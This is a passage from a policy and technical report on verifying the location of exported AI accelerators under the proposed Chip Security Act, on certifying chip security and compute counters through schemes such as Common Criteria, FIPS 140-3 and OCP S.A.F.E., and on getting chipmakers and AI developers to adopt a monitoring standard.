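| Which chips | Fixed: data-centre accelerators in the listed export classes, once they leave the United States |
| What a mechanism must achieve | Fixed: reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline | Fixed: one year after the act becomes law |
| Method | Open: any of the four kinds, or a combination |
| Same method for everyone | Open: Commerce may vary it by region and by company |
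| Who runs the landmark servers | Open |
| How often to check, and how precisely | Open |
| Format of the results | Open |

The act covers types of chip rather than named companies, so it would apply to AMD, Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia if they export sufficiently powerful accelerators. It wouldn't cover the largest developers' data centres inside the United States or Huawei's own chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A location rule would not have caught that, because the June text exempts manufacturers that don't design the chips.

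The June text would probably produce several methods. Ping checks suit Nvidia because it sells to cloud companies it doesn't control. Google runs most of its TPUs in its own buildings, so it could use company statements. It may also track them already. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, citing two sources, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses a similar technique to follow TPUs across its data centres. AMD could hire auditors. Commerce would then receive three kinds of evidence of different strength, with no common format.

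Commerce could still bring the methods together, since its first report has to recommend a set of mechanisms. It could recommend requiring every covered chip to answer the same challenge-and-reply message from any landmark server Commerce has approved. At IAPS's rate, 100 shared landmarks would cost $2.5 million a year, compared with $7.5 million if Nvidia, AMD and Google each ran 100. With shared servers, no chipmaker would have to judge its own chips, and an allied government could run a landmark too.

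The act covers only the location of chips. The July 2025 draft included "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, among the methods for Commerce to study. The June 2026 text no longer names them, although Commerce may study any other method it thinks appropriate. This was a missed opportunity for anyone who wants a standard that counts operations. The law might still help them indirectly, since it would allow Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later.

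### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had a location feature working before Congress acted. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as optional software that estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature depends on recent GPUs' confidential-computing functions, so Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell and was looking for ways to support the H100's generation and the one before it.

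The product, Fleet Intelligence, monitors chips as well as locating them. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying The Register, explains that software on the customer's servers collects data on power draw, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay. The software signs the data with a security certificate that Nvidia puts in each data-centre GPU during manufacture, then sends it to an Nvidia server. Nvidia and export officials can then compare the results with the site on the export licence.

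If Nvidia's server times the reply, the distance limit holds even when the customer is dishonest. If the customer's software measures and reports the delay, the customer could alter the measurement before the GPU signs it, just as it could alter a power reading. Neither account specifies which side times the reply. A shared standard should require the landmark server to do so.

Reports differ slightly on which overseas cloud providers must run the software under Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) refers to AI cloud providers that rent out Nvidia's chips and mentions no exceptions, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers to only "some" providers that specialise in AI computing. The announcement seems to leave out companies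 that buy chips for their own use, and a shell company could claim to be one.

Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. But it hasn't disclosed how it will enforce this or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia's strongest sanction would be to stop supplying the provider, but it would lose sales by doing so. That conflict of interest is a good reason for a regulator to receive the evidence directly.

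### Whether the technology is ready

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking rules and to hold a full review of feasibility and standards first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

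Nvidia's conduct has weakened this argument. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do what the bill required, though they "never put anything in writing", according to Infobae. Nvidia did not confirm this. Eight months after the association's statement, the company required some customers to use its own location software.

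Critics of the original 180-day deadline noted that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimated that a software rollout could take as little as six months. The June text gives companies a year and does not direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks. It also starts with a public assessment, similar to the review the industry groups wanted.

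It is less certain that location checks would work on other chipmakers' products, since the public demonstrations used Nvidia's GPUs. A chip without a protected signing key can't prove which chip is replying, and adding a key would require new chip hardware. The flexible list of methods partly solves this, because such a chip could rely on audits. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that the list also covers data centres with no outside connection.

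### Whether the checks create new weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on how much the software collects and who can connect to it. In the same month that it found the B300s, Lava reported a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a common Nvidia monitoring tool, that let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. Nvidia has since fixed it. DCGM Exporter does not check locations, but Fleet Intelligence collects similar readings. A minimal ping check needs only a random number, a signature and a clock, so it would give an attacker much less to exploit.

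The other fear is that the US government could use the checks to control foreign customers' chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies there are any. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations but argues that a government mandate would damage trust in American technology abroad. Customers might then consider Huawei more seriously.

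CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. That overstates the clause, which prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require a kill switch but doesn't stop Commerce from requiring one under other powers. Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before operating. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step toward such controls, even though a ping check by itself can't switch a chip off.

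### How hard the checks are to cheat

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who extracted a chip's key could defeat a ping check. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer pings with the copied key while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Checking for duplicate identities wouldn't reveal this, because the real chip would never reply to pings.

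Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint based on small physical differences between chips, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype matched GPUs to their earlier fingerprints with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The method would also have to work despite ageing, temperature changes and new software.

*The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake thousands of locations. The deterrent effect depends on how long it takes to extract a key from each chip. At one chip per day, the assumption used earlier, a laboratory would need 27 years to copy the keys of a 10,000-chip shipment, and the chips would be obsolete long before then. At one chip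 every ten minutes, it would need about 70 days. Nobody has published a reliable figure for current accelerators, and Commerce would need one to decide whether ping checks are enough or inspectors must also visit.

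## Testing and certifying the hardware

In a security evaluation, a laboratory would try to copy a key from a current accelerator and record the time and equipment it needed. This could supply the missing figure for how long copying a key takes. A monitoring standard also needs conformance tests to make sure that chips from different makers report in the same way.

### Testing against the specification

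PCI-SIG runs a well-established conformance programme. Its members bring products to a workshop of about a week, where testers check the electrical signals and then the layers that resend damaged data and carry read and write requests. Teledyne LeCroy's *PCIe® 6.0 Compliance Test Workshop Requirements Series* (2026) covers these checks for version 6.0, along with interoperability tests, which connect products from different makers. PCI-SIG adds products that pass to its Integrators List.

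A place on the list is fairly modest evidence. Synopsys (2023), which sells PCI Express designs to chipmakers, notes that no week-long event can check every parameter in the specification. A product has to pass at only one workshop to be listed, although each workshop brings different devices to test against. A listing also covers only the product tested. Cadence, another supplier of ready-made designs, passed with an eight-lane version made in one TSMC process, according to I-Connect007. A chipmaker that built this design into a 16-lane accelerator would still have to test the accelerator.

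PCI-SIG took more than four years to get from specification to official tests. It released version 6.0 in 2022, according to SC22's *Exploring the PCI Express® 5.0 Compliance Program and PCIe® 6.0 Specification*, and held the first official workshop in late July 2026. Before the workshop, it had to approve test equipment. KOTA Radio's *Latest Kodiak™ Platform Available for Compliance Workshops and Authorized Test Labs* explains that each equipment maker must document its method and show that its tool reports passes and failures accurately. Synopsys' *PCIe 6.x* describes supplying a reference machine that other companies could test against before the official programme began. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card and other products with PCIe 6.0 links went on sale before the first official workshop.

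DMTF has a formal conformance programme for DASH, its standard for managing desktop computers remotely, but its website lists no equivalent for SPDM or Redfish. DMTF publishes free test programs for both, but makers do not earn a certificate by running them. An independent test might have caught the misplaced hashes in the ConnectX-8's certificates.

| Specification | Published | Testing at the end of 2026 |
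|---|---|---|
| PCI Express 6.0 | 2022 | Official workshops and a list of products that pass |
| SPDM and Redfish | In use for years | Free test software, no certification programme |
| UALink 1.0 | April 2025 | Programme planned |
| Ultra Ethernet 1.0 | June 2025 | Makers check their own products |

UALink's April 2026 announcement, reprinted by StorageNewsletter as *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium Publishes Four Specifications Defining InNetwork Compute, Chiplets, Manageability*, invites companies to help develop its tests. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) supplies spreadsheets showing which features are mandatory for each of three types of product, and what to test. Makers then declare their own results. The consortium calls this self-attestation, which is unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce.

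The German test laboratory EANTC tested one Ultra Ethernet feature, packet trimming, at a joint event in 2026. With this feature, an overloaded switch cuts each packet down and forwards the header, so the receiver knows what to request again. In the test, the switch correctly cut 1,000-byte packets to 206 bytes, but the test equipment could not interact with the trimmed packets. EANTC's *Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC)* states that this was not a comprehensive interoperability test.

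For a monitoring standard, testers would have to check the numbers a chip reports as well as its messages. If a chip must report how many operations it has performed, the tester can give it a job of known size. Multiplying two 100,000 by 100,000 matrices, for example, takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or two seconds on an H100 at its peak 16-bit speed. The chip's counter should rise by that amount, within an agreed tolerance. The tester would repeat this in every number format, and with matrices full of zeros, since some chips skip multiplications by zero.

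Short tests would miss some faults. A 64-bit operation counter can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10^19, so on an H100 running at peak speed it would reset to zero after about five hours. A chip with this fault could pass every two-second test and then lose almost the whole count of a 60-day run, unless the auditor read the counter often enough to notice the resets.

### One security evaluation, from start to finish

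Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international framework for security evaluations. Governments developed it in the 1990s to replace separate American, Canadian and European schemes. A chipmaker might seek a Common Criteria certificate for the part of its accelerator that counts operations and signs the total.

The chipmaker first writes a security target, which defines the hardware and firmware the laboratory will evaluate, the attacks they should resist and how thorough the evaluation should be. The chipmaker could include the signing circuit and leave out the counter, or assume that the chip's owner is honest, and either choice would make the certificate almost useless to an auditor. Buyers can prevent this by writing a protection profile, a template for the security targets of one type of product. A monitoring standard should include a protection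 profile that treats the owner as an attacker.

The chipmaker then hires an accredited laboratory, which studies the design documents, repeats some of the chipmaker's own tests and attacks the product. At higher levels it also reads source code and visits the sites where engineers develop the chip. Because the chipmaker pays the laboratory, a certifying body, usually a government agency such as Germany's BSI, supervises the work.

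Seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. A separate scale describes how capable an attacker the product can resist. To place an attack on that scale, the laboratory adds up points for the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment the attack requires, and for how hard it is to get access to the product. The table shows the scores under the general Common Criteria method when two different people carry out the same attack on a chip's key.

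| What the attack takes | Data-centre owner | Outsider with very limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month of work | 4 | 4 |
| One expert | 6 | 6 |
| Restricted design information | 3 | 3 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Access to the chip | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 27 |

An attack that scores 14 to 19 points is rated moderate, so a chip that its owner can break with such an attack doesn't qualify as resistant to moderate attackers. An attack that scores 25 points or more is too difficult to count against even the highest rating. If the security target covered only attacks by outsiders, the chip could get the highest rating even though its owner could extract the key in a month.

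Attacks by a device's owner are realistic. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how their team at the security firm NCC Group injected faults into a device's main chip to try to bypass its secure boot. Such work can take a great deal of effort, but the team showed in a short time that the attacks were plausible.

The laboratory sends the certifying body a confidential technical report. If the certifying body accepts the report, it issues the certificate and publishes a shorter report with the security target. The certificate applies to one version of the product in the configuration that the laboratory tested, and it is usually valid for five years.

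When a chipmaker changes a certified product, it submits an analysis of how the change affects security. The certifying body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change without new testing. After a major change, the product goes back to the laboratory, which reuses as much of its earlier work as it can.

### How the schemes differ

FIPS 140-3 is narrower than Common Criteria and applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and signs messages. NIST runs the programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible marks, and at Level 3 the module must also detect some kinds of tampering and erase its keys. A FIPS laboratory would examine how a chip protects its signing key, but not whether the operation count the chip signs is correct.

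The Open Compute Project launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme in 2023 so that hardware makers wouldn't have to repeat a firmware review for each cloud company. The maker picks a reviewer from an approved list, and they agree on one or more of three scopes. Scope 1 is mainly a source code review. Scope 2 covers the boundaries between protected and unprotected parts, including attestation, and Scope 3 covers physical attacks. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends Scope 3 for roots of trust and long-term secrets, with both a review of the circuit's design code and attacks on the chip.

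The maker receives a detailed private report and fixes what it can. The reviewer then signs a short report that lists the vulnerabilities, rates their severity and identifies the firmware by its hash. An auditor's software could compare that hash with the one in a chip's attestation to check whether an independent reviewer had examined the firmware the chip is running. According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to try this kind of report, for its MI300X accelerators.

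A S.A.F.E. review produces a short report, not a pass or fail result. Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the maker decides whether to publish the report and can withhold unfixed vulnerabilities from it, typically for up to 90 days. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* web page calls listed devices "approved" and offers them a logo. A product can be listed with known vulnerabilities, so buyers should read the report itself.

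SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a lighter method based on Common Criteria. GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, developed it for connected devices, and it is now also a European standard. Makers choose from a fixed menu of security claims, so they don't have to write a security target from scratch. The five levels range from a self-assessment to the attack resistance expected of smart cards. A device maker can reuse the certificate of a chip in its product. The menu has no claim for counting an accelerator's operations, so somebody would have to add one.

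| Scheme | What reviewers examine | Cost | Duration | Firmware updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Whatever the security target covers | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars for chips | 6 to 24 months | Paperwork for minor changes, new testing for major ones |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptography and protection of keys | $200,000 or more | 18 to 30 months, possibly about a year now | Shorter submissions for limited changes |
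| S.A.F.E. | Firmware, trust boundaries and sometimes physical attacks | Depends on the reviewer's days | Weeks to a few months | Reviewers check the differences in each version |
| SESIP | Claims from a fixed menu | Usually less than Common Criteria | 2 to 6 months | Maker must have a secure way to update, and evaluators reuse earlier results |

Laboratories mostly quote prices privately, so the figures for Common Criteria, S.A.F.E. and SESIP are rough estimates. The FIPS cost and the longer FIPS duration come from ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. Time is a bigger problem than cost, which is unlikely to deter a chipmaker because $200,000 is less than a tenth of the price of one 72-chip Blackwell rack.

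### How long the FIPS queue is now

ABI Research also describes a queue of nearly two years before NIST starts its review. Many companies waited about that long, but recent records suggest that the wait has shortened. NIST began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in 2022, and only 19 had completed the process by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff and had issued seven validations in August and September.

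sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* traces a security engine from Amazon that entered the records in May 2025. It waited 329 days for its review to begin, and then needed only 48 days to finish. A network module from Intel waited 250 days and took another 91, sec-certs shows.

NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 contains 181 modules, 55 fewer than in September 2025. None of the 172 it displays comes from Nvidia or AMD. Only 13 modules were still waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST doesn't start a review until the laboratory has paid its fee, which may explain the delay.

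Reviews themselves still take months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the security company SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the module was still going through comments with NIST. A new submission might therefore take about seven months at NIST, after perhaps six at the laboratory. That is much shorter than ABI Research's range, but hardware could take longer than software, and the improvement is recent.

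The programme may not have enough capacity to support a monitoring standard. Five chipmakers, each with one new accelerator and six firmware releases a year, would make 35 submissions annually. At its pace in August and September 2025, NIST would issue 42 validations a year for the whole industry. NIST is automating parts of the process, as atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes, but a person will probably still have to examine the hardware for signs of weakness.

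### A yearly accelerator and a firmware release every two months

Suppose a chipmaker starts selling an accelerator in January 2028 and replaces it with a new model every January. It sends a nearly final chip and its firmware for evaluation in July 2027, then releases new firmware every two months. The durations below come from the estimates above.

| Route | Time needed | Finished | Accelerator on sale for | Newer firmware releases by then |
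|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.A.F.E. | 2 months | September 2027 | Not yet on sale | 1 |
| SESIP | 5 months | December 2027 | Not yet on sale | 2 |
| Common Criteria | 12 months | July 2028 | 6 months | 6 |
| FIPS 140-3, short queue | 13 months | August 2028 | 7 months | 6 |
| FIPS 140-3, ABI's lower figure | 18 months | January 2029 | 12 months | 9 |
| FIPS 140-3, ABI's upper figure | 30 months | January 2030 | 24 months | 15 |

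On ABI Research's lower figure, the certificate would arrive in the month the accelerator's successor went on sale. On the upper figure, it would arrive as the chipmaker launched the generation after that. The hardware certificate would still be useful, because data centres keep accelerators for years after the maker stops selling them. The firmware certificate would be much less useful, because it would cover a version nine to 15 releases old.

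Such a gap has already occurred in software. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptography for the Go programming language, released version 1.26.0 of its module while an earlier version was still waiting for NIST's comments. The new version couldn't join the queue until another NIST programme had certified its source of random numbers.

If someone finds a flaw in certified firmware, a data centre operator could have to choose between installing a fix that has not been certified and keeping the certified version with its flaw. A standard that accepted only certified versions would penalise operators who installed the fix.

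A certificate can also lapse without any change to the product. According to Lawlor's slides, all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, expire on 22 September 2026. A monitoring standard would need a date for retiring old requirements too, and that date should allow for accelerators that stay in service for five years or more.

### Keeping up with updates

One remedy is to certify only the root of trust, which changes much less often than the rest of the chip. NIST's list includes "sub-chip" modules from Samsung and Kioxia, so a maker can already submit one part of a larger chip. NCC Group has reviewed Caliptra's start-up code and firmware separately under S.A.F.E. With a certified root of trust, the auditor could rely on the chip to report accurately which firmware it was running after every update, but still wouldn't know whether that firmware counted operations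 correctly.

The chipmaker could reduce this problem by putting the counter in fixed circuitry inside the certified part. It would still have to repeat the physical tests for each generation, because an attack on the power supply can work on one version of a circuit and fail on another made with a different process. One hardware evaluation a year is manageable.

Another remedy is to review only what has changed. Under S.A.F.E., the reviewer compares a new release with the version it has already examined and checks whether the changes open any gaps in the threat model. If a full review took 100 person-days and each comparison took 10, six releases a year would take 150 person-days (one full review and five comparisons) instead of 600. But small changes can interact, so the reviewer should probably repeat the full review every year or two.

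The S.A.F.E. framework requires makers to have every production version reviewed. Converge Digest's *OCP launches Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program* reports that the programme was meant to replace the habit of reviewing a device only once, when it is first produced. S.A.F.E. therefore suits frequent firmware releases better than the older schemes do, but an auditor would want reviewers to publish every report whether or not the maker agreed.

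Certifying the chipmaker's development process is the fastest way to handle firmware updates. Inspectors check how a company writes, tests and releases its firmware, then trust it to issue updates without a separate review of each one. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, runs a scheme for network equipment that combines such audits with product tests, and rivals including Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei have taken part. For monitoring, though, this approach would rely on the chipmaker's good faith, which is what a foreign government is least likely to trust.

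A sensible standard would combine the first two remedies. Each accelerator generation would need a hardware certificate for the root of trust and counter, and each firmware release would need a published review of what changed since the previous one. Auditors could accept an urgent security fix without a review for a grace period of perhaps 60 days. Under the timetable above, operators would then rarely run firmware more than one release newer than the last one reviewed.

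The hardware evaluation would also have to begin earlier. The S.A.F.E. framework encourages makers to bring in a reviewer while defining the chip's architecture, and again when the specifications are about 80% complete. A flaw found at either point costs far less to fix than one in a manufactured chip. The laboratory could test the root of trust and counter on a small trial chip before the full accelerator existed, but it would have to confirm the results on the final product.

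### Certification between rival states

More than 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates under the main agreement, but normally only up to EAL2, or EAL4 for protection profiles that the members have written together. Some European countries recognise higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. An accelerator that had to resist tampering by its owner would need a demanding evaluation, and even friendly governments might not accept each other's results. China and Russia do not belong to the agreement.

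China tests cryptographic products under its own rules, which closely follow the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. Chinese companies also use the American programme, and Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision had modules on NIST's list. Their submissions show that they want customers who require a FIPS certificate, but provide little evidence about whether the Chinese government would rely on an American certificate for a chip that reported on American developers.

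Two rival governments could agree on a set of published tests, which each would run in its own laboratory before issuing its own certificate. This would double the cost of testing, which is small, but each side would see for itself how the chip behaved. The governments would need a procedure for cases in which one laboratory passed a chip and the other failed it. The attack scores described earlier would at least show where the two laboratories disagreed.

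Open designs would help both laboratories. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose that owners compile FlexHEG's open-source firmware updates themselves. The secure processor would accept an update only if an agreed number of parties had signed it. Each government could therefore wait for its own laboratory's review before signing.

This arrangement is a problem when governments disagree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months or stop working, so a government that refused to sign updates could eventually shut down everybody's chips. They propose letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which would avoid the shutdown but might also remove recent security fixes.

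Even if the design is open, the factory could build something different. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from a state than attacks on individual chips. Cutting into chips with an ion beam doesn't scale to thousands of them, but a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing spreads through a whole production run.

Random sampling helps against both threats. If every chip in a shipment of 10,000 has a backdoor, inspectors can find it by examining a single chip, provided they can recognise it. If an owner has altered 100 of the chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only 10, inspectors would have to examine about 2,600 for the same chance.

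At $40,000 a chip, destroying 300 would cost $12 million and destroying 2,600 would cost $104 million. Inspectors would therefore probably X-ray most of the sample and cut open a few. They should also choose the chips themselves after delivery, because a supplier that knew the sample in advance could make sure those chips were clean.

### Making tampering evident

In arguing for hardware that makes tampering evident, Ansari sets different goals for different attackers. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly alter firmware or disguise its computing jobs, which signed firmware and secure boot can make difficult. A better-funded group might read keys from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, and the standard should make such an attack cost more than compliance. Against a state, the goal would be for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector could find later.

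Small counting circuits may not meet the middle goal. Ansari suspects that the proposed budget of 40,000 transistors per security block is too small once designers add protection against power analysis and voltage attacks. A larger block would still take up little of the chip, but a laboratory should test the finished circuit before anyone relies on its published size, since the estimate may be too low.

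The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a seal made from a loop of optical fibre whose cut ends form a random pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they fit the seal and check it against the photograph when they return. A similar seal on a server could show that someone had opened the server, and FIPS laboratories already test whether seals and coatings reveal tampering.

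The argument for tamper evidence is that a government would have to alter thousands of chips to cheat on a large scale, and each altered chip would give inspectors another chance to catch it. Tamper evidence also needs less secrecy than a tamper-proof design, since inspectors from both sides can examine the seals.

The main objection to relying on seals is that inspectors may discover a broken one too late. A developer could break the seals the day after an inspection and complete a 60-day training run before the inspectors returned. Short-notice visits would reduce that risk. So would a sensor that immediately reported an opened enclosure, although a state might be able to defeat it.

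Ordinary repairs would also break seals. A site with 10,000 accelerators has about 1,250 eight-chip servers, and if 5% of them needed opening each year, technicians would break slightly more than one seal a week. Broken seals would soon be too common to count as evidence of tampering unless the standard let an inspector watch each repair, remotely or in person, or required the operator to send the opened server for examination.

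## Getting competing developers and chipmakers to adopt the standard

No law yet requires chipmakers to build a certified counter or developers to buy one, so companies could ignore even a finished standard. Developers don't want rivals to learn from the monitoring data. Many of Nvidia's customers depend on software written only for its chips, and companies that design accelerators want different things from companies that only buy them.

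### What monitoring data would tell a rival

Anthropic raised the secrecy problem in the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power and compete with it, may "gain insight" into how much computing it needs (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A monitoring standard would gather similar information from every supplier in one place.

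The size of a developer's clusters is the least secret part because anyone can estimate it from published contracts. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia GPUs once all the capacity is running. Assuming a rent of $3 to $5 per GPU-hour, the contract covers roughly 850,000 to 1.4 million GPUs.

The training schedule is more sensitive. The 60-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier performs about 4.8 × 10^24 operations every two weeks. If the developer published its total that often, a rival would see the figure rise when the run began and fall when it ended, and could guess when the next model would come out.

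Detailed readings could also reveal a model's structure. In one common training method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and exchange an adjustment for each weight after every step. Each group usually sends each adjustment about twice. If an adjustment is 2 bytes and each group sends about 4 terabytes per step, the model has about a trillion weights.

Developers may be more secretive about how they divide their computing among uses than about how much they have in total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's IPO prospectus doesn't break down its capacity by type of chip or explain how the company divides it between training, research and customers. Outsiders can still work out from the accounts that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The AI Futures Project's disclosures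 would make the full breakdown public every two weeks.

### Three ways to protect the data

The simplest remedy is to report only totals, and only rarely. If the same 10,000 chips kept up that pace for a year, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The 60-day run is a sixth of this, and neither a rival nor a regulator could pick it out, so yearly totals can't show whether a single run crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

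Another remedy is to give an auditor the full records under a duty of confidence and publish only the verdict. Financial auditors already work this way, and developers have begun to accept something similar. In a September 2026 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". An evaluator with such access could learn more than a compute log contains.

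But a contract doesn't protect the records from a government. The newsletter AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand information from METR, a non-profit that investigated several AI incidents for developers. A foreign developer would therefore have reason to refuse an American auditor. Staff also change jobs, and a small pool of qualified auditors would end up working for several rivals. The auditor could reduce these risks by reading the logs only on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions.

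The third remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. Each day the developer hashes its job log together with a long random number and gives the hash to the auditor. If the auditor later has grounds for suspicion, the developer must hand over the log and the random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, a rival could work out guessable figures in the log by trial. If a record held only a number of chips between 1 and 100,000, the rival could hash every possibility in under a second and find the match.

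The developer can arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it, and then prove that one job belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of a million jobs, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A commitment prevents the developer from rewriting its records, but the records could have been false from the start. The auditor also needs an independent reason for suspicion, such as a power reading that doesn't match, and a rule about who decides whether that reason is good enough. A standard should treat a lost log as a failed audit, since a developer with something to hide would otherwise delete it.

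| What matters | Yearly totals only | Confidential auditor | Commitments opened on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Rivals can estimate it | Hidden from rivals | Hidden until opened |
| Training schedule | Hidden | Hidden from rivals | Hidden until opened |
| Model structure | Hidden | Auditor may see it | Hidden until opened |
| Detecting a run over a threshold | Not possible | Possible | Possible once something prompts a check |

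The best arrangement is probably for the developer to submit a commitment every day, the auditor to open a few randomly chosen jobs each quarter as well as any suspicious ones, and the public to learn only whether the developer passed. Rival governments would probably want more.

Rented chips should also encrypt each report so that only the auditor can open it. Otherwise, if Anthropic rents TPUs in a data centre that Google runs, Google could read Anthropic's operation counts on their way to the auditor.

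### CUDA, and why Nvidia gains least from a common interface

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers run general calculations on its graphics chips. Most AI engineers now write their programs in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that began at Meta. When a program multiplies two grids of numbers on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls a CUDA library that Nvidia has tuned for that generation of chip. Other CUDA libraries handle communication between GPUs. If no library does what engineers need, they write their own GPU code in CUDA's version of C++.

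AMD's competing software, ROCm, copies many of CUDA's commands, and AMD supplies a tool that translates much of the code automatically. The translated program may still run slowly until somebody retunes it. Google's TPUs use a different compiler, so custom GPU code usually has to be rewritten by hand.

Suppose switching to another chipmaker's hardware takes 50 engineers a year, at $500,000 each, for a total of $25 million. That is about 6% of the price of 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, so the other chipmaker would need to offer a discount of more than 6% to make up for it. For a buyer of 100 accelerators, the switching cost would be about six times the price of the hardware. Lock-in is therefore much weaker for the largest developers, though even they would lose time.

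Anthropic has largely escaped dependence on a single chipmaker. Forlini reports that the company built its own software to assign work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, which took "years of significant investment". Anthropic therefore has a mixed interest in common interfaces, because they would give smaller rivals part of the capability it paid to build.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that companies with large existing networks of users tend to oppose compatibility, while companies with small ones tend to favour it. Shipment shares from late 2025 illustrate why. If a common interface freed a tenth of each chipmaker's customers to choose again, and they divided evenly among the five largest designers, Nvidia would lose about 4.5 percentage points of the market, Google would lose 0.2, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei would each gain 1.5 to 1.7. The assumption of an even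 split favours the small makers. If the customers chose in proportion to existing shares, nobody would gain or lose.

A monitoring standard threatens Nvidia much less than a common programming interface would, because a shared format for reporting operations doesn't make CUDA code run on AMD chips. Nvidia would mainly give up control over how others verify its chips. It has already joined rivals on Caliptra and optical links, and it sells its own monitoring through Fleet Intelligence. It would probably accept a standard more readily if Fleet Intelligence could produce reports in the common format for an independent party to check.

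### Developers that buy chips and developers that design them

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail how one developer buys from several chipmakers. The table takes the contracts listed by Tom's Hardware and groups them by accelerator type. For Google, it uses the higher figure from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Where a figure is a range, the shares are based on its midpoint.

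| Accelerator | Suppliers | Amount (billions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, Google and other TPU providers | 408 to 433 | 52% |
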